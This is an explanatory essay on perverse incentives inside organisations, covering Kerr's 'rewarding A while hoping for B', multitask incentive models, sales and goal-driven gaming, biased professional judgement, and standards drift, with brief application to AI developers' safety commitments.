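# Perverse incentives inside companies, and when leaders should give up revenue to remove them

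## What a perverse incentive is and how it threatens a company from within

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that gives people a reason to act against its purpose, or against another commitment of the company that set it. For example, a bonus for every contract signed can lead a salesperson to sign up customers who cannot pay. Economists and organisational researchers have written about the problem for decades, and much of their evidence comes from hospitals, universities and government offices as well as firms.

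Perverse incentives matter most where a company has made promises that cost money to keep, such as a promise to hold back an unsafe product. Organisational integrity is the match between what a company says it is committed to and what it does when keeping the commitment is costly. An observer learns very little from a promise of safety that has never delayed a launch or lost a sale. Perverse incentives weaken integrity by rewarding people inside the company for doing what it has promised not to do.

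Rewards are often tied to a number, usually a proxy measure that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. From 2009, for instance, New Zealand's government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. As the commentary *Beyond Targets* points out, the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to have every patient wait six hours. Some gap between the measure and the goal is unavoidable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic journals, which would ideally know whether other researchers can replicate a study before they accept it. That information does not exist yet when the editor has to decide, so the editor relies on a proxy.

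The gap between a measure and its goal widens once people compete on the measure. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) imagines a teacher who gives marks for asking questions after noticing that students who ask them learn more. Students then ask more questions, including some that waste the class's time, and the number of questions is no longer a sign of learning.

Gaming means raising a measured score without producing the thing the score stands for. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, looked for it in the records of four hospitals. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, they counted those at exactly 360, the longest stay that met the six-hour target. If the records were accurate, about 10% of these patients would be at 360 minutes. At one hospital, 24% were in 2011. Staff were stopping the clock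 while patients were still in the department, or moving patients to short-stay units, where the target no longer applied. The target also did some good, and the researchers conclude that gaming grew after the hospitals had made their real improvements. The hospital that started with the lowest share of patients within six hours raised it from 55.5% to 97.8%, but the second figure includes any effect of gaming.

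### Kerr's argument

England had tied money to a similar emergency target. New Zealand relied on publicity in local newspapers and on informal pressure from the health minister, and its hospitals gamed the target anyway. So perverse incentives can also exist outside bonus schemes.

Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, published the best-known account of the general problem in 1975 and revised it two decades later. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) starts from the uncontroversial premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Yet many organisations reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want.

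Few of Kerr's examples involve a bonus. Universities hope for good teaching, but other universities hire professors based on their publications. A government office that bases next year's budget on this year's spending rewards spending, even though it hopes for thrift. The source of someone's income can have the same effect. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists appointed by the court earned $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. That number is only suggestive, since most people who reach such a hearing may really be incapacitated, and Kerr doesn't compare Broward with a county that paid flat fees.

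Targets can distort work even when the people pursuing them are sincere. The Ford Pinto met its goals for speed to market, fuel efficiency and cost. Safety was not among the specified goals, and *Goals Gone Wild* (2013), a critique of goal-setting, argues that the car met the others at safety's expense. Economists have since built formal models of this shift of effort towards measured work. Shares can also create a perverse incentive, because an employee who owns them gains from whatever raises the price before she can sell, whether or not it helps the company.

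*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) complains that accounting research later narrowed Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay and stopped examining the other ways companies shape behaviour. Bruce Skaggs and colleagues argue in *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A* that organisations often punish the conduct they ask for, sometimes unintentionally. Fisher College of Business gives the example of leaders who insist that failure is acceptable in the pursuit of great success. An employee who has watched a colleague suffer for a failed project will conclude that failure is not acceptable.

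### The manufacturer and the insurer

Kerr's 1975 article examined two companies in more detail, one of them a manufacturer. Kerr asked staff in two of the manufacturer's divisions how much approval or disapproval they would expect for conduct such as making a risky decision that was based on the best information available but turned out wrong, setting easy goals and then meeting them, and always agreeing with the boss. Management wanted initiative and independent judgement, but many employees expected approval for avoiding risk and conforming.

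The survey covers only one company, and it records what employees expected, which may differ from what their managers would have done. Those expectations are arguably more useful for predicting behaviour, though. Kerr recalls that he added the data as a compromise after reviewers objected to the article's tone. The 1995 version omits the manufacturer and keeps a condensed table of common follies. According to the table, firms hope for candour and early bad news but reward good news "whether it's true or not", and they hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects.

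The other company was a large insurer in the eastern United States. Its group health division wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much mostly kept quiet, so the count picked up mainly underpayments. A doctor's statement often left it unclear which of two operations had taken place, and the two carried different benefits. A clerk could write to ask, but that would delay the claim, and the division also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. New hires in several sections soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

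Annual raises did little to improve accuracy. Outstanding employees received 5%, but each section could have at most two of them. Nearly everyone else received 4%, and even someone guilty of gross negligence received 3%. Many employees were indifferent to the extra percentage point, but they did care about attendance, because they lost the whole raise after three absences or late arrivals within six months. The firm therefore got attendance rather than the performance it hoped for.

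Employees could game even the attendance rule. The firm counted the number of absences and not their length, so ten days away counted the same as two. A worker close to a third absence could stay on sick leave for the second until the first was more than six months old. Employees with twenty years' service could do this on 90% of their salary, tax-free.

In the 1975 version of the article, Kerr treated the raises as partly offsetting the habit of overpaying, but in the 1995 version he wrote that they made it worse. The earlier reading seems to fit the facts better. In both versions he reports that employees tended to ignore the pay-it-out rule because an error lowered their raise by only one percentage point, and such a weak penalty for errors of every kind would also weaken the incentive to overpay. The case still shows how a one-sided measure pushes errors in one direction, but it is poor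 evidence of how much money the insurer lost, because Kerr gives no figure.

Kerr suggests that such systems survive because managers are drawn to simple, quantifiable standards, overweight work they can easily see, and sometimes put fairness ahead of results. He also suggests that the rewarder may be hypocritical and getting exactly what it wants. His example is judges who promise to be tough on crime while defence lawyers pay for much of their election campaigns. Similarly, if executives privately prefer fast launches to careful ones, a bonus for speed is working as designed, and the company's public commitment to care is false. An outsider would see the same bonus and the same launches whether the executives wanted this result or had made a mistake. How they act after someone shows them the mismatch is probably better evidence of what they want than anything they said before.

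### When rewarding one thing and hoping for another makes sense

Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that Kerr asks for a consistency that real organisations cannot have. They argue that modern organisations often serve two contradictory goals, and that three conditions make an inconsistent reward system reasonable.

The first condition is a gap between the official goal and the work itself. A police force officially fights crime, but much of the useful work its officers do resembles social work, and a force that rewarded only crime-fighting would harm both itself and the public. The second is rapid change. A government cleaning up Eastern Europe's industry in the 1990s might have had to support a badly polluting factory for a while to reach a cleaner economy later, and someone who looked only at that period would see just the contradiction.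 The third is a permanent conflict between demands. In a matrix structure, an employee answers both to the head of a product and to the head of a technical function, whose demands will never fully agree.

Boettger and Greer's remedy is to teach people to handle conflicting demands. They read Kerr as wanting an organisation in which "no one needs goodness", because the rewards already encourage the right behaviour. They think this is impossible and also demeaning to the people who work there. Kerr concedes that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work whatever the rewards, but he argues that an employer who relies on this is a "fortunate bystander" who has done nothing to cause the good behaviour.

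Schnedler (2008) provides some formal support for the reply in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, which models an employer who pays an employee according to a performance measure. In the model, the best measure favours tasks that the employee finds easy, rather than weighting each task by its value to the employer. This is presumably because the employer ends up compensating the employee for effort one way or another, and so gains by encouraging effort on easier tasks. A mismatch between what a company rewards and what it values therefore does not prove that the company has made a mistake.

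This reply only partly defends the insurer. Speed and accuracy did conflict there, which meets the first requirement, but nothing in the system discouraged clerks from overpaying. No customer complained and no manager counted the error. In a matrix structure, a manager is at least responsible for the neglected goal and will object. The reply seems to hold where someone with authority defends the unrewarded goal, staff have the training and freedom to weigh the two goals, and neglect shows up early enough to correct. It is weakest where the reward is strong and the damage is slow or hard to see. Even when goals really conflict, Manheim warns that a number chosen as a compromise, without settling the underlying disagreement, can be worse than no number, and he recommends structured discussion of the goals first.

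### Why the threat is internal

Under a perverse incentive, each person responds sensibly to the rewards on offer, perhaps within the written rules, and the company ends up breaking a commitment that none of them set out to break. This can happen without an intruder or an employee who steals or sabotages, the threats security staff tend to worry about.

Unlike employees responding to a perverse incentive, a lone fraudster hides from the company and usually acts against its rewards as well as its rules. Dismissing the fraudster removes much of the problem, but dismissing a claims clerk at the insurer would have changed very little, because the next hire would have learned the same rule within weeks. The boundary is not always clear. Tenbensel and colleagues describe a continuum from creative classification to outright falsification, and a strong enough incentive can push many employees along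 it together. Sales targets did this at Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not requested.

Pressure from an outsider, such as an investor threatening to sell or a minister demanding better figures, is different again. It may well start the trouble, but the outcome depends on the company's own arrangements. All four New Zealand hospitals faced the same target and minister, yet the amount of gaming varied between them. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the high levels more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives. That explanation relies on what people happened to volunteer in 68 interviews, since the interviewer never asked about gaming.

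The finding about senior managers points to the main difficulty, which is that the people with the power to remove a perverse incentive often benefit from it. Kerr observes that firms seldom check whether a new management programme was worth its cost. He explains that the staff who would run the check often introduced the programme themselves and persuaded top management to pay for it, so a rigorous evaluation could only embarrass them. The outside consultants have no more reason to ask for one.

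This difficulty is acute for AI developers, meaning here the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer generally also decides whether its model has reached a trigger, and it earns revenue from releasing the model. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The directors' duty does not by itself change what a product manager's bonus or an engineer's shares reward.

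## Predicting distortion from what is measured and paid

Kerr collected cases in which an organisation's rewards had already gone wrong. Economists have tried to predict such failures from the pay plan. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They started from a puzzle about fixed wages, which was that firms offer much less incentive pay than earlier models predicted. In those models, employers used bonuses to make people work harder and limited bonuses mainly because they also make a worker's income depend on luck.

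In Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation, most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and so favor a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to work out when a fixed salary is better.

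### One worker and two tasks

Suppose a worker has two tasks and her employer can measure only one of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. The worker decides how much effort to give each task, and how hard she finds the work depends only on her total effort. Because the unmeasured task pays nothing extra, any bonus on the measured task draws all her effort there.

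A fixed wage can be useful in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that a worker is content to do a certain amount of work for it, and may even enjoy the work. She needs extra pay only to go beyond that amount. Up to that amount, she doesn't mind how she divides her effort, so she is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

In an invented example, a worker puts effort a into a measured task and effort b into an unmeasured one, for a total of T. The first ten units are no burden to her, and beyond ten her burden is (T − 10)²/2. The value of her work to the company is 4√(a·b), which is zero if she neglects either task completely.

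With no bonus, she works ten units and splits them five and five as asked. The value of her work is 4√25, or 20. The company then offers a bonus of 4 per unit of a. She adds effort until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus for it, which happens when T − 10 = 4, so she works 14 units and puts them all into a, because b earns no bonus. She works 40% more than before and her measured score nearly triples, but the value of her work falls to 4√(14·0), or zero, and the company owes her 56 in bonuses.

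| Pay plan | a | b | Value to the company | Cost of effort to the worker | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 per unit of a | 10.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 4 per unit of a | 14 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| 2 per unit of both a and b | 6 | 6 | 24 | 2 | 22 |

The best bonus on a alone is zero, since even a tiny one moves all the effort to a. The company could achieve the result in the last row only if it could measure both tasks. Compared with that result, it gives up 2 with a fixed wage and 30 by paying 4 per unit of a.

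This result depends on two assumptions, which anyone applying the model to a real job should check. The first is that the company needs the unmeasured work. If the value were 2a + 2b, so that one task could fully replace the other, a bonus of 2 on a would raise the value from 20 to 24. The second is that the worker will do a useful amount for a fixed wage. If every unit of effort were a burden to her, she would do nothing for a fixed wage, and the company would have to find a way to measure b.

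Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor renovating a home. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time but can't easily measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. They prove that if this unmeasured work is essential, the best contract includes no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Measuring the finishing date more precisely would not change this.

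In most jobs, a bonus for measured work displaces only some of the unmeasured work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula covers this case. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus rate is the value of one more unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. For example, if an extra unit of measured work is worth 3 and displaces half a unit of other work worth 4 per unit, the best rate is 3 − 2, or 1. If the other work is worth 6 per unit, the best rate is zero. When doing one task makes the other easier, as when drilling basic skills makes it easier for a teacher to teach harder ones, the company should pay a higher bonus than if the tasks were unrelated.

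Real firms' pay plans fit the model fairly well. At the time of the article, managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees in the same chains kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it. An employed manager has less reason to do so, and a strong bonus on this month's sales would weaken that reason further. This evidence covers only which contracts firms choose, so it doesn't show what would happen to the restaurants if the chains changed those contracts.

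### Baker's angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons the employee can't control. Distortion is how far the work the measure rewards differs from the work the company values, which Baker expresses as an angle.

Distortion is the angle between two arrows, each defined by a list of numbers with one entry for each of the employee's tasks. The first list shows how much one more unit of each task adds to the company's value, and the second shows how much it adds to the measured score. At zero degrees, the score rewards every task in the right proportion. At 90 degrees, working for the score does the company no good on balance, and beyond 90 degrees it does harm.

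Suppose a support employee can take more calls or solve callers' problems more thoroughly. A unit of effort is worth 3 on the first task and 4 on the second, but the score counts only calls. The value arrow is (3, 4), the score arrow is (1, 0), and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. In Baker's model each task has its own cost, here half the square of the effort spent on it. With the best possible bonus on calls, the gain (value minus cost) is 4.5, compared with 12.5 if the score weighted both tasks correctly.

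The company therefore gets 36% of the possible gain, which is the square of the cosine of the angle. This rule holds generally in the model when there is no risk. A cruder score that weighted both tasks equally would have an angle of about 8 degrees and get 98% of the gain. A rough measure of the whole job can therefore be much better than an exact measure of half of it.

In Baker's model, tasks don't compete for the employee's effort, so the bonus on calls fails to encourage problem-solving but doesn't reduce it, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it would. Predicting the damage in a real job requires knowing what work the score leaves out and whether people will take effort from that work to raise the score.

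Past data can give a misleading estimate of the angle. A score and the company's value may have risen and fallen together for years because both depend on the state of the market. The angle depends on how the company's value changes when an employee changes her behaviour to raise the score, and records from before anyone was paid for the score may reveal little about that. Manheim's teacher made the mistake of relying on an earlier correlation when he started giving marks for questions.

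### Which pay plans to worry about

Steep bonuses are the most obvious warning sign, because a distorted score that is useful with a small bonus can be harmful with a large one. Suppose a salesperson can make good sales, worth 3 each, or sell to customers who don't need the product, which costs the company 1 per sale in refunds and complaints. The score counts both kinds of sale equally. Under Baker's assumptions, the best bonus is 1 per sale, which produces a gain of 1. A bonus of 2 produces no gain, and a bonus of 3 produces a loss of 3.

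A bonus with a threshold creates a much stronger incentive near the threshold than its average rate suggests. If a company pays $10,000 for reaching 100 sales, the average is $100 a sale, but the hundredth sale earns the employee $10,000 and the 101st earns nothing. On the last day, someone with 99 sales has a strong reason to find one more by any means, while someone with 60 has no reason to try. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model uses bonuses that rise at a constant rate. Their earlier work shows that this can be best when an employee can watch her results accumulate, because the reward for further effort stays the same however much she has already achieved.

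Shorter measurement periods create more deadlines. A sale on 31 March and one on 1 April are worth almost the same to the company but may be worth very different amounts to the salesperson. Shorter periods also leave out more of the consequences. A bank that pays loan officers each quarter for new loans pays for a bad loan long before the borrower defaults.

Harm to outsiders is harder for a company to notice, because the company may leave it out of both its performance measures and its own list of what is valuable. The company then sees little gap between what it measures and what it values, and the incentive plan looks like a success. An AI developer can count launches and revenue within the quarter, whereas harm from a model's misuse may appear later and fall mostly on the public.

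A steep bonus can still make sense, however. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), a theory paper, considers companies that pursue both profit and social impact and can measure profit better. It finds that such a company may do best to appoint a manager who is biased towards impact and give him strong financial incentives to offset the bias. To see why, suppose the worker in the two-task example cares about b so much that each unit is worth 2 to her. Without a bonus she would put 12 units into b and none into a, and the value would be zero. A bonus of 2 on a makes her willing to split the work evenly, and the value rises to 24. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a manager cares that much, especially when candidates know that the company is looking for it.

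### Salespeople and the calendar

Sales offers a good test of these predictions because firms keep detailed records and often pay by quota. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Non-Linear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) compared US manufacturers' sales at different points in their financial years, using data from 1985 to 1992. Companies don't all end their financial year in the same month, so he could separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of Christmas or summer. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning.

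An earlier version, Oyer's *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (1995), reports that in many industries prices were also substantially lower towards the end of the year, but this explained only part of the rise in sales. Oyer suggests that all salespeople can vary their effort over the year, but only some can influence when a customer buys. It is hard to tell from firm-level data how much of the pattern comes from extra effort, which helps the company, and how much comes from sales moved between months.

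*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) used much more detailed data from a single large software vendor. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), the data covered 412 salespeople and close to 8,000 deals over seven years. The average deal was worth around $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%.

The vendor's commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) describes a typical schedule in the industry: 2% for someone who sells $100,000 of software, 5% for $500,000, 8% for $1 million, and up to 25% for $8 million. If the rate applies to everything sold that quarter, two $500,000 deals would earn the salesperson $50,000 in different quarters but $80,000 in the same quarter. She can offer the customer a discount to sign in the quarter that earns her more, and nearly all of that discount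 comes out of the company's revenue.

For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the price. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. If the averages Kwak gives are right, that is very roughly $170 million to $220 million over the seven years.

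Larkin's figure is a cost and doesn't show that the vendor would have been better off with another plan. Kwak, who had worked in the industry, suggests that the commissions may have produced enough extra work to make up for the lost revenue. He also thinks experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay, and that some would leave. A reader with 25 years in the business replied that salespeople usually need a manager's permission for discounts that large, and that the pressure to close deals comes from executives chasing quarterly numbers.

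Managers appear to respond to their own quotas. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms. A manager who is just short of a quota has a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson or lower that person's quota, whether or not it helps the firm. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13–15% of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers. A company that relies on managers to catch gaming should therefore check what it pays them for.

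Steenburgh, however, used records of individual salespeople and found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder rather than shift the timing of orders. This seems compatible with Larkin's result, because Steenburgh studied a different kind of bonus and salespeople probably differ a great deal in how much control they have over prices and dates. Those who can't change the date of a sale can earn the bonus only by selling more.

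A more recent experiment provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. Behavioural economists had proposed that people work harder if they receive a bonus in advance and have to return it when they miss the target, because losing money feels worse than failing to gain it. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* reports a test of this idea at 294 car dealerships, which were randomly assigned to receive the same bonuses either before or after the sales period. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months.

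The researchers attribute the loss to gaming. Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024) adds that the fall came from the car models with small bonuses. Dealers seem to have moved their effort to the cars on which they had more to lose, much as the two-task model would predict. Every dealership had some kind of bonus, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses were worth paying at all. It does show that a company can test a pay plan before adopting it everywhere. The researchers had urged such a test because the programme involved $66 million in bonuses.

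### Goals and cheating

Money was at stake in all these cases. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether a goal alone could make people misreport their work. They gave 154 undergraduates seven rounds of a word game, with one minute per round to make as many words as they could from seven letters.

The researchers told 57 students to do their best. They gave another 44 a goal of making nine words per round, with no reward, and the remaining 53 the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. The goal was hard; only about a tenth of students in a pilot study had reached it. Students then checked their own answers with a dictionary and reported anonymously whether they had made nine valid words. One extra round used a different set of letters for each student, so the researchers could match reports to answers without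 knowing anyone's name.

Among students told to do their best, 10.5% overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with a goal and no reward and 30.2% of those with a goal and a reward. Students were most likely to overstate when they had just missed. When they had made exactly eight valid words, the rates of false claims were 15%, 34% and 48% in the three groups. Some of these could be honest miscounts, but miscounting should also sometimes lead students to understate their results, and students with goals overstated significantly more than they understated.

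The evidence that goals increase cheating is reasonably good when the paid and unpaid goal groups are combined, but weaker for unpaid goals alone. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. On a two-sided test, the difference between students with an unpaid goal and students told to do their best would not meet the usual standard of significance. The study also found no significant difference between paid and unpaid goals, but with groups this small it could easily have missed one.

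Most students were honest even when they could have taken money anonymously. Only one took a dollar without first claiming to have earned it. The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words, although the researchers think the one-minute limit left little room for extra persistence to help. They also say that goals may not increase cheating much where others can see the results. The findings therefore apply best to work that employees report themselves, such as a consultant's billable hours. Managers should look most closely at results that only just meet a target.

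Later research has asked whether different goals would cause less cheating. *How to Set Goals That Lessen the Temptation to Cheat* (2020) summarises an experiment in which 231 students solved anagrams and reported their own results. When the researchers said the task would evaluate performance, 61% inflated their results. When they said it was meant to develop skills, 44% did, which is still a large share. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports on a study that linked a series of high goals to mental depletion and unethical behaviour. This is another reason to worry about short periods, since each one ends with a new target.

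Researchers disagree about why goals have this effect. *Motivated to disengage* argues that the wish for a reward only partly explains it and that commitment to a high goal can itself lead people to set aside their moral standards. But Schweitzer and colleagues had measured students' commitment before the game, and those who later overstated their results were no more committed than the others.

### The dispute over goal-setting

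*Goals Gone Wild*, which first appeared in 2009, is a much broader attack on goal-setting than the earlier word-game study. Ordóñez and Schweitzer worked on both, joined on the later article by Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman. The article accepts that specific, challenging goals have improved performance in hundreds of experiments, but argues that researchers have overstated these benefits and largely ignored the harm, which in many situations outweighs the benefits. It recommends that managers treat goals like prescription medicine, and provides a "warning label" of ten questions, including whether a goal is too narrow and whether its time horizon is right.

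Much of the article's argument rests on corporate disasters. Sears, the American retailer, set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Staff at MiniScribe, a maker of disk drives, shipped bricks to customers to meet a shipping target. These cases show that people will sometimes act dishonestly to meet a target, but not how often hard goals have this effect, because the article doesn't compare these companies with others that set equally hard goals and stayed honest. At Sears, it is also difficult to separate the effect of the goals from that of the pay, since the repair staff were on commission.

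The experiments the article cites are better evidence that goals narrow attention. In one, by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph with errors in grammar and content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than those given a goal of correcting one. In another, by Gilliland and Landis, people had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality. Adding a second goal for the neglected work may therefore fail if that goal is harder to meet or measure.

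Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who did most to develop goal-setting theory, replied in 2009 with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of poor scholarship and of relying on anecdotes. They had already written about the pitfalls of goals in 2006 and recommended control systems, chief executives who set an ethical example, and firing offenders regardless of how much revenue they bring in.

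The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their language suggests. *Goals Gone Wild* quotes Locke and Latham as saying that harder goals produce better performance if a person is committed, able, and "does not have conflicting goals". The last condition excludes jobs like the one in the two-task model, where the worker can raise one result only by neglecting another. Most of the experiments used simple tasks with a clear score, such as solving anagrams. They are good evidence that a hard goal raises that score, but little evidence about a job in which half the work isn't measured.

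Schweitzer and colleagues partly support Locke and Latham's remedy, since they also expect less cheating where people must account for their results. The remedy seems sound for misconduct that a control system can detect. It helps less when employees stop doing work that nobody measures, because they have broken no rule and there is no offender to dismiss. It also depends on executives being willing to lose a high earner, which their own targets may discourage.

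## Predicting drift that nobody intends

A salesperson who times a deal to raise her commission knows what she is doing. But incentives can also change what people honestly believe. A company's standards may then drift, meaning that they loosen gradually without anyone deciding to loosen them.

Unintended drift can happen in four steps. People read ambiguous evidence in their own favour, small exceptions become the normal standard, employees who go along get promoted, and those who object leave. Researchers have tested the first step in experiments. Evidence for the others comes mostly from case studies and interviews, which are better at showing how drift happens than how often.

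### Reading the evidence in one's own favour

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues ran the best-known experiment, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the design in detail. Pairs of students read the same file on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment while their legal costs mounted. If they failed, a judge who had read the same file set the payment. Each student also privately guessed the judge's figure and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000 of it.

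Some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guess. Those who knew their side in advance guessed in its favour and were less likely to settle. Everyone had the same facts and the same reason to guess accurately, so the difference seems to come from reading the file with a side to defend.

In a later experiment with 98 MBA students, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. Among pairs who negotiated as usual, the plaintiff's guess of the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, more than two-thirds of the actual award of $30,560. About 35% of these pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Their guesses were only $4,676 apart on average, and 4% failed to settle.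 In earlier work, telling students about the bias had made no difference, because they expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The instruction to list weaknesses also warned students that judges often disappoint both sides, so some may have changed their guesses because of that warning. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their side first, but the effect was much smaller. They call the replication a success, although their Bayesian analysis favours the hypothesis of no effect. The bias probably exists, but the original numbers probably exaggerate it.

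Experienced negotiators seem to have the bias too. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When researchers asked which other districts were comparable, each side tended to give answers that favoured itself. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, points out that this was not an experiment and that negotiators may have answered strategically. A company that justifies its standards by what "comparable" firms do can choose its comparisons just as freely.

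### Auditors and advisers

Auditors have a built-in conflict of interest, because the company whose accounts they check also hires them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

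The difference is barely statistically significant, and the cases were hypothetical. But these auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Asking them to work out the correct accounting before judging the company's version had no significant effect.

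A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people to play buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When asked how much their role had moved their valuation, the two groups reported shifts that add up to only about $1 million.

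The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more when their client did better, and some hoped for further business from the client. Pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their client's side. If a company removes the launch bonus from its safety reviewers, they may therefore still lean towards launching, because they work for people who want to launch. But money may matter more than this experiment suggests, because each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers.

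*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this is right, harsher penalties for fraud will do little to prevent such bias. Penalties can deter deliberate lying, but an auditor who believes her own favourable judgement has no reason to think they apply to her.

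### Findings that have not held up

Some well-known results in the psychology of dishonesty are no longer safe to use. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top rather than the bottom. This appealed to companies and governments because it cost almost nothing. Part of the evidence was a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists check published research, found that its data were fabricated. The journal withdrew the paper in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021).

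The paper's two laboratory studies also proved unreliable. In 2020 the original authors and two other researchers published six further studies, none of which reproduced the effect. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later described a separate problem with the data in one of the original laboratory studies.

Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that in 2024 another journal issued an expression of concern about a 2008 paper on dishonesty by Dan Ariely, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper. The 2008 paper claimed, among other things, that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a 2018 replication by many laboratories found no such effect. Some researchers also attribute cheating under a series of high goals to mental depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. That explanation is doubtful too, because large replications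 in 2016 and 2021 found little or no depletion.

The case for drift doesn't depend on any of these findings. Max Bazerman was an author of both the retracted paper and the auditing experiments. The retraction doesn't concern those experiments, but an independent replication would make them more convincing.

### How an exception becomes the standard

A biased judgement does more damage if people use it as the baseline for the next one. The standard example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings in the joints of a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (first published in 1996), Vaughan (2015) examines why NASA kept flying the shuttle even though its engineers had known for years that the seals were being damaged.

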